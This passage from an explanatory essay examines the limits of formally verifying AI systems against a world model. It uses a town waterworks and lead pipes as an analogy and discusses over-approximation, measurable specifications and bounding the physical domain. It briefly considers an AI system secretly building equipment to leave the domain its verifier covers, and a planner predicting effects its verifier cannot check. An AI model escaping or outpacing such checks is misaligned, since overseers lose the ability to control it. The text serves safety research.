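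If people don't revise the model, they may see no sign of trouble. For example, if the town replaces its pipes with a new kind of plastic, different substances may get into the water while the model and its certificate stay the same. The system is then like the AI in the earlier objection to Armstrong, which never had a crisis because it could never leave its original ontology. Time-limited deployment forces people to re-examine the model, but they still have to find out about the new plastic.

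### Replies that work in some places

A world model can deal with unknown dangers by over-approximation, which means allowing for more than can really happen. A reader of Kolly and Segerie asked whether a world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in a computer. Another commenter replied that it could instead treat an action as dangerous whenever it couldn't rule out that the action exploits some flaw. Training would penalise such actions, so the AI system would learn to prefer simple ones that are easy to verify. The commenter acknowledged that it is an open question how much useful work a system trained this way could do, and that even a useless object could meet a requirement for safety alone.

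At the waterworks, engineers could assume that any chemical the works hasn't used before might release any substance from the pipes. The verifier would then reject the cheaper disinfectant, even though the model still has no variable for lead. This precaution is practical for the waterworks because it can keep using the old disinfectant, but a laboratory that develops new drugs can't restrict itself to familiar chemicals. The precaution also fails if the model treats the two disinfectants as the same action because it records only how well each one kills germs.

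Restricting the task helps most when all the relevant harm is caused by something people can measure. Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example of protecting someone's hearing by keeping the sound level below 80 decibels. This rule requires no understanding of music, so a new theory of harmony wouldn't affect it.

Tap water could be handled similarly, since the harm from drinking it depends mainly on what it contains. The specification could require that tap water contain only listed substances, each within a limit. This forbids lead even if nobody has thought of it, and any substance discovered later stays forbidden until people add it to the list. Verification is then harder, because the verifier has to prove what comes out of every tap, and the old model isn't good enough for that. But the engineers would find this out when the proof failed, before anyone drank the water.

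A chatbot's output also passes through a narrow channel, but a list of permitted words wouldn't make it safe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when they appear out of context. Developers can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The harm depends on the readers as well as the text, so the world model would have to include the readers.

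Engineers can also limit where a system operates. Omohundro expects current physical theories to hold for particle energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from black holes and other extreme gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. To exceed the limit, people have built machines like the Large Hadron Collider, which has 27 kilometres of magnets and reaches about 10¹³ electronvolts. An AI system would find it hard to build such a machine unnoticed, so engineers could use the known theories to bound the time and energy it would need to leave the domain where those theories apply.

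This limit protects against unknown laws of physics, but not against unknown consequences of known laws. The crust in the lead pipes, for example, dissolves at ordinary energies. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote in 2023 that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide could take hundreds of processor cores several days, and that researchers still couldn't reliably predict which materials would be superconductors. Another commenter expected an advanced AI to build a specialised neural network for such problems. The planner could then predict effects that the verifier couldn't derive from its model, even if both relied on the same physics.
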